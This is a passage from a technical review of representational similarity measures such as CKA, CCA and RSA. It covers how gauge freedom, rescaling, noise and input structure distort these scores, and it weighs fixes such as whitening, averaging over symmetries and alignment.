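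which is smallest when the two lengths are equal. Each neuron thus has one preferred scale. Only permutations remain free, and they don't affect the RSM.

The same reasoning applies to a linear layer, where the change of basis $D$ can be any invertible matrix. If $V$ is the weight matrix before the layer and $W$ the one after it, the weight decay penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $DV$ and $WD^{-1}$, which depends on $D$ only through $G=D^\top D$. When $V$ and $W$ have full rank, exactly one $G$ minimizes the penalty, so weight decay determines $D$ up to a rotation or reflection, and CKA is unchanged by either.

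The argument assumes that training gets close to the minimum and penalizes both sets of weights equally. Normalization layers complicate it because they cancel the scale of the preceding weights. Godfrey and colleagues also note that their theory leaves out the effect of weight decay on rescaling. Still, by this argument, random factors between 0 and 2 may exaggerate the differences in scale between networks trained in the same way.

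Godfrey and colleagues tested trained networks with an experiment called stitching, in which they connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start, and trained only the connection. With an arbitrary linear connection, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, which scored about 91% on CIFAR-10. With a connection that could only permute and rescale, it lost less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. Permutation and rescaling thus seem to account for much, but not all, of the difference between separately trained networks.

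### When even a rotation matters

Rotations don't change CKA, but they may change the result of an analysis that includes a step performed neuron by neuron. Karasan found a clear case in parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components of a dataset to keep. The method compares each component's variance with a reference. The analyst builds this reference by shuffling each neuron's activations across the inputs, independently of the other neurons, and recomputing the components. Shuffling destroys the correlations between neurons, so a component whose variance exceeds the reference presumably reflects real structure.

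The reference depends on the basis, as an example with two neurons shows. If the first neuron has all the variance and the second is constant, shuffling the first neuron's values doesn't change its variance. The largest component's variance is then no greater than the reference, so the method keeps no components. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives each neuron half of the variance and makes the two perfectly correlated. The largest component still has the full variance, but shuffling breaks the correlation and reduces the reference to about half, so the method now keeps one component.

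Karasan applied random rotations to the residual stream of language models that use RMSNorm, which leaves the function they compute unchanged. The number of retained components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 combinations of a model and a text passage, even though the spectrum (the set of component variances) stayed the same up to rounding error and the shuffles used the same random seed before and after the rotation.

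That count treats a change of one component the same as a change of ten. In the full analysis, which also standardized each neuron, the typical change was 2 components out of about 39. But the analysis used the components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and a rotation changed 26% of these yes-or-no decisions in the median comparison. Repeating the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

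Karasan also computed two scores from dot products between representations, which rotations preserve. Rotating the basis changed these scores by less than $10^{-7}$, and they separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score.

Similarity comparisons often include steps that make their results depend on the basis, as does parallel analysis, though it doesn't compare networks. Examples are standardizing each neuron before computing an RSM and using Pearson correlation, as in the original version of RSA.

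### Should a measure ignore every invertible map?

Kornblith and colleagues argue against using measures such as CCA that are unaffected by every invertible $D$, even though a linear step can undo any such $D$. Their first argument concerns small numbers of inputs. Three inputs to a layer of two neurons give three points in a plane. Unless the points lie on a line, they form a triangle, and an invertible map followed by a shift can turn any triangle into any other. CCA subtracts the average and is unaffected by invertible maps, so it equals 1 for any two such layers.

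Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe stimuli, and its representations of those stimuli are linearly independent, some invertible matrix maps them to any other linearly independent set of the same size. A similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear transformations must therefore give all of these layers the same score.

More inputs can often solve this problem. Armenta's 25,000 images, for example, far outnumber the 2,048 features of ResNet-152. But a convolutional layer has a separate activation for every filter at every position in the image, so it can have more activations than the dataset has images.

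Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different random starts, then tried to match each layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another by picking the most similar one. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. CCA did so 1.4% of the time when they averaged the correlations and 10.6% when they averaged the squared correlations, which is no better than guessing. In Transformers, where all layers have the same width and the probes were 75,804 tokens, CCA did about as well as CKA, so its failure on the convolutional networks doesn't show that ignoring invertible maps is always a mistake.

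Their deeper objection is that scale carries information. Gradient descent first learns along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes how later layers train. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to share their largest principal components. CCA can't distinguish a pair of networks that agree only on these components from a pair that agree only on tiny ones, which may be mostly noise.

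Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity measures on Transformer activations taken before and after a step that multiplies each neuron by a learned factor. Linear CKA matched corresponding layers 78.6% of the time before this step and 95.6% after it, while CCA's accuracy was identical at both points. They see this as evidence that the factors carry structure that CCA misses. However, we could merge the factors into the next weight matrix without changing the network's function. The activations after the step would then equal those before it, and CKA's accuracy would drop back to 78.6%. The factors therefore reflect something consistent about how these networks train, but the function alone doesn't determine whether they are in this step or in the next weight matrix.

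*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related doubt about whether a measure should ignore batch normalization, which rescales each neuron according to its statistics over a batch of inputs. Batch normalization is an invertible linear map, but it changes the network's behaviour. This happens because the later weights don't compensate, and a measure that uses only one layer's activations can't show whether they do.

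### The identifiability reply

The case for ignoring invertible maps comes from research on identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internal representations. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) consider models that give each label $y$ a score $f(x)^\top g(y)$ and turn the scores into probabilities. Here $f(x)$ is the final representation of the input $x$ and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

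Suppose that two such models assign the same probabilities to every label for every input. Then the log of the ratio between the probabilities of any two labels is also the same, and it equals the difference between their scores. For a fixed label $y_0$ and every other label $y$,

$$f(x)^\top\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr)=f'(x)^\top\bigl(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\bigr).$$

If the representations have $m$ dimensions, choose $m$ labels for which the vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix $L$. Let $L'$ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. The equations become $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, and so

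$$f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x)\quad\text{for every }x .$$

The two representations therefore differ only by a linear map. This map is invertible if the representations $f(x)$ also span all $m$ dimensions, which Nielsen and colleagues assume. Conversely, any invertible linear map leaves the probabilities unchanged if the label vectors change to match. Klabunde and colleagues recommend ignoring exactly the differences the researcher considers irrelevant. If the researcher cares only about such a model's outputs, these differences are the invertible linear maps of its final layer.

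The result applies only to the final representation, and only if the probabilities are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues show that a small difference in outputs guarantees a high CCA score if we measure the difference by the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence provides no such guarantee, since it gives little weight to labels to which the first model assigns very low probability. Two models can have nearly zero divergence and still have representations that no linear map brings close together.

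Both positions are reasonable because the two measures suit different purposes. CCA is suited to testing whether two final layers could support the same outputs with unrestricted weights. CKA can assess how easily a readout with limited weights could use the two layers, since Harvey and colleagues showed that it measures the agreement between readouts fitted with a penalty on large weights.

Switching to CCA would not remove the stimulus gauge, however, and can make its effect larger. No matrix maps the four-neuron ring at an offset of 0 to the same ring at 45 degrees. With probes spread densely around the circle, the four canonical correlations between these rings are 1, 1, 0.89 and 0, which average 0.72, while CKA is 0.94. The two components with the most variance, which represent the input's direction, match perfectly between the rings, but CCA gives equal weight to the two smaller components,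 which don't.

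## What does a high or low similarity score say about function?

Researchers infer from a low similarity score that two networks compute different things, and from a high score that they compute the same thing. Each inference needs its own justification, because a measure can be sensitive to irrelevant differences and insensitive to important ones.

A low similarity score does not imply that two networks differ in function. Both kinds of gauge freedom lower CKA between networks that perform equally well, though only to 0.82 for the four-neuron ring and to about 0.9 for Armenta's rescaled image classifiers. Much lower scores are possible even when the function stays exactly the same.

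### One function, many matrices

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe study linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute $y=W_2W_1x$ with hidden representation $h=W_1x$. For networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, they describe every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the training error.

Changes of basis account for some of these pairs. Others differ in how the hidden layer treats inputs that vary but don't matter to the task. Suppose that the input is $(x_1,x_2)$ and the correct output is $x_1$. The weights

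$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&c\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

give the right answer for every $c$. The second hidden neuron carries $x_2$ with strength $c$, and the output layer ignores it. On the four probes $(\pm1,\pm1)$, the CKA between the network with $c=0$ and any other is $1/\sqrt{1+c^4}$, which is 0.71 for $c=1$, 0.24 for $c=2$ and 0.11 for $c=3$.

With more neurons and inputs, the hidden representations can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing the outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe showed this on a task in which the network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant and still gave optimal outputs.

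They sort the optimal networks into four types, according to what else the weights minimize. Size here means the sum of the squared entries.

| Solution type | What it minimizes besides the training error | RSM on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | Unique |
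| Minimum weight-norm | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Unique |

The last two types rule out every $c$ except 0, because a larger $c$ increases the activations and the weights without improving the output. The hidden layer can then vary only by an orthogonal transformation, which doesn't change the RSM. For the minimum representation-norm type, the hidden RSM is the matrix square root of the RSM of the network's outputs, so it reflects the task directly. In the hierarchy task, items close in the tree have similar representations. The minimum weight-norm RSM mixes this structure with the similarities among the inputs, so the two types can have different RSMs for the same function.

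Braun and colleagues measured the RSA score between pairs of networks while randomly varying their weights among the optimal solutions. When either network was of the least-squares type, the score fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two computed the same function. When both were of a minimum-norm type, the score stayed constant, but it was below 1 if one was minimum weight-norm and the other minimum representation-norm. In these linear networks, then, different RSMs imply different functions only if both networks are of the same minimum-norm type.

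### Noise in the weights restores a link

Some practical advantage might push networks towards the types with unique RSMs. Test error and robustness to input noise both depend only on the overall map $W_2W_1$, so neither gives these types an advantage or favours any value of $c$ in the example.

Noise in $W_2$ changes the output in proportion to the hidden activations, and noise in $W_1$ changes it in proportion to the size of $W_2$. A network that is robust to weight noise therefore needs small activations and small output weights, which is the definition of the minimum representation-norm type. In the example, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each output weight adds $\sigma^2(1+c^2)$ to the average squared error, so the added error is ten times as large for the network with $c=3$ as for the one with $c=0$.

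Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST from small initial weights. They altered the networks in ways that preserved every output, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons with no outgoing weight. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

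Training can also favour small weights without any noise. Weight decay does so explicitly, and gradient descent often does so by itself in networks with many more weights than they need. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that SGD leads one class of deep linear networks to matching representations even when their widths, depths and training data differ. By contrast, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that, among thousands of recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, those with equal performance can have very different internal solutions.

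Robustness to weight noise doesn't fix the gauge of the four-neuron ring. If the noise has no preferred direction, it causes the same average error at every offset, because rotating the inputs, the weights and the noise together changes nothing. The sum of the squared weights is also the same at every offset, which is why the trained rings kept turning despite weight decay. The uniqueness result requires a linear network.

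### Shifts and noise that the output layer ignores

An earlier line of work lowered CKA by moving some of the representations. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a set of representations with a copy in which some of the points have moved a distance $t$ in one direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the network's output doesn't change. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of points that stay in place and $S$ the set of those points. For centered representations, as $t$ grows,

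$$\mathrm{CKA}\;\to\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions that the original representations occupy. The reason is that the largest differences in the copy's RSM are now between points that moved and points that stayed, and the original RSM may barely reflect that division.

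A single outlier is enough to make the similarity score very low. Moving one point far from the rest has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so $\rho=1/n$ for $n$ inputs. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier whose original length was typical, the score approaches about 0.001 as the outlier moves farther away.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved one class of images away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to 0, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both versions. Moving a single image was also enough, but only when they moved it very far.

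They then retrained the network to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Making all the layers look as dissimilar as possible reduced accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%, and making them all look similar reduced it to 85.5%. Other target patterns included a Christmas tree and a goblin. These networks were deliberately manipulated, and Davari and colleagues say some of the transformations may not arise in many applications. However, they cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused unusual CKA patterns in wide networks that nobody had manipulated.

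Irrelevant activity can have the same effect as irrelevant shifts. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train recurrent networks to solve a task in a new way by penalizing similarity to an existing network. They decided against CKA as the penalty because a network could lower it by keeping the old solution in some neurons and filling the rest with noise that doesn't affect the output.

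Strong independent noise makes all inputs about equally dissimilar, so the RSM approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. If the old solution occupies $k$ dimensions and the comparison uses $P$ probe inputs, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$. For a three-dimensional solution and 10,000 probes, this limit is 0.017. The derivation assumes many more noise neurons than probes, but with fewer noise neurons the score would be even lower.

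Linear predictivity, or how accurately a regression on one network's activations predicts the other's, can reveal what happened. The old network predicts the noisy one poorly, but the noisy one predicts the old one perfectly because it contains a copy of the old one. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalized predictivity in the second direction.

The resulting networks differed in function, though mostly under conditions that training rarely or never covered. In one task, networks had to remember an angle. All 40 networks trained in the usual way stored it as a fixed pattern of activity, while the first penalized network stored it in a pattern that kept rotating. That network did better than the standard ones on the hardest trials, which combined long delays with strong noise, and worse on trials with short delays. A low score can therefore hint at a functional difference that ordinary test performance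 doesn't reveal, but researchers still have to test behaviour to find it.

### A perfect score between opposite classifiers

Two networks can have a similarity score of 1 and still compute different functions. For example, a classifier might score each label by the dot product of its final representation with a vector for that label. Multiplying the representation by −1 while keeping the label vectors fixed changes the sign of every score, so the most likely label becomes the least likely. CKA doesn't change under orthogonal transformations such as multiplication by −1, so the CKA between the original and negated representations is 1. No measure that uses only one layer's activations from each network can rule out such cases, because the output also depends on the later weights.

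Even the restricted types of linear network have this problem. The minimum weight-norm RSM stays the same when we rotate the outputs or swap two of them. Two networks of this type can therefore have identical RSMs even if one has learned the labels "cat" and "dog" the wrong way round.

A more modest conclusion from a high score is that later layers could extract the same information from both networks. Harvey and colleagues support a version of this by showing that CKA is equivalent to the average agreement between linear readouts. But the average gives most weight to whatever varies most across the probes, which may not be what the task requires.

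### Too few inputs

CKA can be high between unrelated layers if there are few probes and many neurons. Suppose two layers have $p$ neurons each, and every activation is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of an RSM compares an input with itself and is close to $p$. The off-diagonal entries are random and typically only about $\sqrt p$ in size. For $n$ probes, the squared diagonal entries add up to about $np^2$ and the squared off-diagonal entries to about $n^2p$.

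Only the diagonal entries match between the two layers. They are always positive, whereas the products of off-diagonal entries are as often negative as positive and cancel on average. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

For 1,000 neurons, the CKA score without debiasing is 0.91 with 100 probes, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.09 with 10,000, although the true similarity is 0 in each case. Debiased CKA removes this upward bias.

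Irrelevant noise can raise or lower the ordinary CKA score. Noise in one network brings its RSM closer to the identity matrix, which lowers its score with a network with a structured RSM. If both networks have strong, independent noise in many more neurons than there are probes, both RSMs approach the identity and the score approaches 1.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

The probes can also have structure that any network is likely to pass on to its representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth list this among the known confounds, citing Dujmović and colleagues (2023), and note that much of the earlier literature concerned very different systems that appear similar. The stimulus gauge causes the opposite error, in which similar systems appear different.

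For example, suppose that a set of photographs varies greatly in brightness. One layer represents brightness along with whether the picture contains an animal, and another represents brightness along with whether it contains a vehicle. In each layer, brightness has a variance of 9 and the other feature a variance of 1, and the three features are uncorrelated over the probes. By the formula for CKA in terms of principal components, the score is

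$$\frac{9^2}{9^2+1^2}\approx0.99 .$$

A linear readout could find the animals using the first layer but not the second. If all the photographs were equally bright, CKA would be 0.

Davari and colleagues found high similarity scores between networks that had learned very different things. They compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels, which it could only memorize. CKA was relatively high in the early layers, although the filters looked completely different and linear classifiers showed that the features were not equally useful. Shared structure in the images is a likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes.

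A high linear predictivity score doesn't show that two networks compute the same function. In the random walks of Braun and colleagues, least-squares networks predicted other networks well even when the two computed different functions. The score depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched. A least-squares network can keep information about inputs that its own task doesn't require, and a regression can use that information to reconstruct almost any other layer.

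### When similar outputs guarantee similar representations

For the final layer of models with scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$, the identifiability result connects outputs with representations, but only if the two models' outputs are exactly equal. In practice, the outputs of two trained models never are, so we need to know how close they have to be for the representations to be similar.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a 2025 paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, shows that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output distributions is small. The proof constructs a second model by rearranging the first model's label vectors, together with the clusters of inputs that belong to them, and then lengthens the label vectors in both. As the vectors get longer, the correct label's probability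 approaches 1 in both models. The models still rank different labels second, but those labels' probabilities are so small that the difference hardly affects the divergence. In a simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. One represented trucks between cars and ships, and the other represented them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA correlation was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, nearly as large as the losses. The pair therefore shows that models with nearly equal performance can have different representations, but it doesn't show that this can happen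 when their outputs are also nearly equal.

Nielsen and colleagues get a guarantee by replacing the divergence with a distance that also gives weight to unlikely labels. It compares the models' log-probabilities after dividing them by their spread across inputs or labels. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' $M$-dimensional representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$. That measure stays the same under an invertible change of basis if the label vectors change to match.

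The theorem requires more labels than dimensions, and both the representations and the label vectors must span the whole space. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. The two image classifiers had two-dimensional representations, so the distance had to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55.

The later paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Logits are the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$, here shifted so that they average 0 over the labels, and $d_{\text{logit}}$ is the root mean square distance between the two models' vectors of logits. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

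$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the representation and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary. With 50 dimensions, a weakest variance of 0.5 and a squared logit distance of 5, mean CCA must be at least 0.8. The models need the same labels and the same number of dimensions, and $\mu_m$ must be positive. A single direction with very little variance can make the bound useless.

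The bound also lets us infer from a low score that the two models compute different functions. In this example, if mean CCA is below 0.8, the squared logit distance must be greater than 5. The difference may lie entirely in labels to which both models assign very low probability, so it need not affect any prediction.

A small divergence also guarantees a small logit distance if no label's probability ever falls below some $\tau$. The guarantee is

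$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have a $\tau$ above $1/50{,}000$. To guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, the divergence would have to be less than about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher. On CIFAR-100, students that matched the teacher's probabilities through the divergence had a mean CCA of 0.52 with it, and students that matched its logits had 0.76. Their accuracies were similar, at 48% and 49%. On images of birds, a linear classifier could hardly recover attributes such as crest colour from students that matched probabilities, although the teacher represented them clearly. Students with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to use their representations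 for another purpose.

The bound does not hold in the other direction, since CCA, like CKA, gives a perfect score to the opposite classifiers. Nielsen and colleagues define another measure that uses the label vectors to calculate how one model's representations should map to the other's. If any $m$ shifted label vectors are linearly independent and the representations span the space, this measure is 0 exactly when the outputs are equal. But anyone with both models' representations and label vectors can compute the outputs and compare them directly.

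### How well the scores track behaviour in practice

A measure without a guarantee may still be informative about the networks people actually train. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, using 19 vision models and 20 image sets. They mostly used the layer just before the output. For each image set, they trained a linear readout on every model's activations and compared the readouts' answers and mistakes. They then checked whether pairs of models with similar representations also behaved similarly.

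The paper's overview mentions nine measures of representations and ten of behaviour, but its methods section defines eight and nine, respectively. The table gives the average correlation with behaviour for the five measures whose values the text reports. Procrustes distance is the distance left between two centered and rescaled sets of representations after the best rotation or reflection has aligned them.

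| Measure of representational similarity | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The three measures at the top all compare the overall geometry of the representations. They also separated trained from untrained models best. The two groups were on average 3.73 standard deviations apart under Procrustes distance, but only 0.57 under CCA and 0.55 under linear predictivity.

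This separation may explain much of the correlation. The models included untrained versions of four architectures, which naturally behave differently from trained models. If four of the 19 models were untrained, then 60 of the 171 pairs compared a trained model with an untrained one. A measure could do well just by distinguishing those pairs from the rest. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined coarse distinctions, not finer ones such as those between models that differ only in their random initialization. Their results are a reason to prefer CKA to linear predictivity for coarse comparisons, but they don't show that two trained models with a CKA of 0.9 behave more similarly than two with a CKA of 0.8.

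The choice of readout also matters. The behaviour in this study came from new linear readouts, not from the models' own output layers. CKA is itself an average over linear readouts, so some correlation was to be expected. Bo and colleagues add that a different kind of readout, such as one that uses only a few neurons, could change the ranking.

CCA's last place doesn't necessarily contradict the theorems, which treat invertible linear maps as irrelevant only when there are more labels than dimensions. The models in this study learned 1,000 classes, and some standard image classifiers have 2,048 features in their last hidden layer, so those classifiers don't meet the condition.

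### What a network computes and how it encodes its inputs

Whether gauge dependence is a defect depends on the researcher's aim. It causes errors for someone studying what a network computes, because a low score caused by the four-neuron ring's offset is not evidence of a different function on tasks that respect the symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth argue that the same sensitivity may be useful for studying how networks encode their inputs, since it can distinguish axis-aligned codes, in which each probe has its own neuron, from mixed ones.

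A researcher interested in encoding can conclude more from a low score, but needs an extra assumption to get from the RSM to an axis-aligned code. The identity matrix means only that the four representations are perpendicular and have length 1. The vectors

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

also have these properties, and every neuron takes part in all four. ReLU excludes this possibility, because two vectors without negative entries can have a dot product of 0 only if they share no active neuron. The conclusion is therefore sound for the raw RSM of a ReLU layer. It doesn't hold for a layer whose activations can be negative, and CKA alone can't support it because centering introduces negative values.

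The conclusion also applies only to the chosen probes. If the probes were the four diagonal directions instead, the ring at 45 degrees would be the axis-aligned one. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that a symmetry may leave the inputs with no preferred axes, in which case "axis-aligned" has no clear meaning. Both rings consist of four identical neurons spaced 90 degrees apart, so although one has a neuron dedicated to each compass point, it would be misleading to say that they use different kinds of code.

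An engineer might have a third aim, which is to replace the early layers of one network with those of another without retraining the rest. The gauge affects whether this works, so the RSM is a poor guide. Rotating the ring by a quarter turn leaves the RSM unchanged, but every wind direction computed by the old output layer is then 90 degrees off.

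## Which fixes remove the dependence, and what do they cost?

To remove the gauge dependence, a comparison has to ignore more than the rotations and reflections that the RSM already ignores. But as Klabunde and colleagues point out, it then cannot distinguish representations that differ only by the changes it ignores.

The four-neuron rings with offsets of 0 and 45 degrees make a good test. Both reproduce every wind direction exactly, but their CKA is 0.82 on the four compass points and 0.94 on the whole circle.

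### Whitening and CCA

Whitening rescales a layer's activity so that it is equally strong in every direction. Cain describes it as a way of fixing the gauge for changes of basis. It replaces each representation $h$ by

$$\tilde h=\Sigma^{-1/2}h,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[hh^\top],$$

so the dot product of two whitened representations is $h(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h(x')$. A change of basis $D$ turns $\Sigma$ into $D\Sigma D^\top$, and

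$$(Dh(x))^\top(D\Sigma D^\top)^{-1}Dh(x')=h(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h(x').$$

The whitened RSM is therefore the same for every invertible $D$.

Like CCA, whitening gives faint noise as much weight as the input, and it needs many more probes than neurons. With $m$ probes, $m$ neurons and an invertible $H$, the estimate of $\Sigma$ is $HH^\top/m$ and the whitened RSM is

$$H^\top\left(\tfrac1m HH^\top\right)^{-1}H=mI,$$

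which is the same table for every network.

CCA compares whitened layers and has a related problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the average canonical correlation between unrelated representations peaks when the number of neurons roughly equals the number of probes. Keeping only a fixed number of principal components before running CCA largely avoids this but discards the rest.

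Neither method removes the stimulus gauge. In the four-neuron ring, $\Sigma$ is the same at every offset, with $1/4$ on the diagonal, $1/(4\pi)$ for neighbouring neurons and 0 for opposite ones. The activity splits into four uncorrelated patterns. Two carry the wind direction, each with a mean square of 0.25. The third is the total activity of the four neurons, with a mean square of 0.41. The fourth is an alternating pattern, the activity of neurons 1 and 3 minus that of neurons 2 and 4, with a mean square of only 0.09.

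Whitening amplifies the alternating pattern most, and this pattern depends strongly on the gauge. After whitening, the cosine between perpendicular winds is −0.40 at an offset of 0 degrees and 0.38 at 45 degrees, a range of 0.78 compared with 0.50 before.

The same patterns explain the two imperfect canonical correlations between the rings, 0.89 and 0. The 0 comes from the alternating pattern: mirroring the circle about its horizontal axis leaves the first ring's pattern unchanged but reverses the sign of the second ring's, so the two are uncorrelated.

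The 0.89 is less reassuring than it looks. It comes from the total activity, which is lowest when the wind blows from a preferred direction and highest midway between two such directions. One ring's total is therefore highest where the other's is lowest, and the correlation between the totals is −0.89. CCA scores this as a good match because it allows negative weights.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

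In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to correct the opposite error, in which networks look alike because they receive the same inputs. They found that the RSMs of different networks correlate strongly with the RSM of the inputs, especially in early layers. They therefore regress the input RSM out of each network's RSM before comparing the networks. They report that the corrected scores can distinguish semantically similar networks from random ones where earlier measures fail.

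Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this correction can't in general remove the stimulus gauge. Write $K^0$ for the similarity of the inputs and $K_g$ for the RSM after a gauge transformation $g$. The corrected RSM is

$$K_g-\alpha_gK^0,\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{\mathbb{E}[K^0(x,x')\,K(g^{-1}x,g^{-1}x')]}{\mathbb{E}[K^0(x,x')^2]} .$$

We now substitute $x=gy$ and $x'=gy'$. The symmetry preserves the distribution of the inputs, and if it also preserves their similarities, then $K^0(gy,gy')=K^0(y,y')$. The numerator becomes $\mathbb{E}[K^0(y,y')K(y,y')]$, which doesn't contain $g$. The method therefore subtracts the same matrix in every gauge, so the difference between two gauges doesn't change.

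In the four-neuron ring, the correction makes the comparison much worse, lowering the CKA between the rings on the whole circle from 0.94 to about 0.001. The similarity of two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them, and $\alpha$ is $1/2$, so the correction subtracts half that cosine from the RSM. This removes exactly the part that comes from the two wind-direction patterns, on which the rings agree. Only the total activity and the alternating pattern remain, and both depend on the gauge.

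### Averaging over a known symmetry

If we know the symmetry, we can derive a fix directly from the definition of a gauge transformation. Replace each entry of the RSM by its average over all the transformations in the group:

$$\bar K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{g}\bigl[K(g^{-1}x,g^{-1}x')\bigr].$$

Here $g$ is uniformly distributed over the group. Changing the network's gauge by a fixed $k$ replaces $g$ with $gk$ in this formula. The average doesn't change, because $gk$ is also uniformly distributed.

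For the ring with half-circle receptive fields, the average for two inputs an angle $\alpha$ apart, divided by the diagonal entry, is

$$\frac{(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha}{\pi}.$$

At right angles this is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, whatever the offset. The formula is the same for any number of evenly spaced neurons, because averaging over all offsets turns each neuron's contribution into the same integral. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth obtain it as the limit of a ring with infinitely many neurons, where the gauge disappears. Averaging therefore gives the four-neuron ring the same table as the infinite ring.

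Adding the RSMs of two layers gives the RSM of one layer that contains all their neurons. Averaging the RSM of a four-neuron ring over rotations of 0 and 45 degrees therefore gives exactly the RSM of an eight-neuron ring, up to a constant factor. Averaging over four rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, gives that of a sixteen-neuron ring. Both larger rings still have a small gauge dependence, so averaging over only a few rotations does not remove it entirely.

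Averaging therefore hides differences between codes that may matter. The eight-neuron ring contains the neurons of both test rings, so one weighted sum of its activations can separate horizontal from vertical winds and another can separate the two diagonal axes. The four-neuron ring at an offset of 0 allows only the first separation. Yet the eight-neuron and four-neuron rings have the same table after full averaging and normalization. Differences in tuning width still appear in the table, because narrower receptive fields give a different average.

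The researcher also has to record the network's response to every transformed probe, which is easy for rotated images but can be difficult in an experiment on an animal.

### Aligning two networks

Alternatively, we can keep each RSM as it is and look for the gauge transformation that makes two networks most similar. With $L_g$ for the second network's RSM after the transformation $g$, the aligned score is

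$$\max_{g}\ \mathrm{CKA}(K,L_g).$$

Changing either network's gauge only changes which $g$ gives the maximum, provided the probes cover the whole input distribution or the symmetry maps the probe set to itself. The two test rings score 1 because a 45-degree rotation turns one table into the other. For 360 images spaced one degree apart, the search requires only 360 shifts of the rows and columns.

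Alignment discards less than averaging. The four-neuron ring and a very dense ring with the same tuning have a CKA of 0.98 at every rotation, so aligning them doesn't raise the score to 1. After averaging, their CKA is exactly 1.

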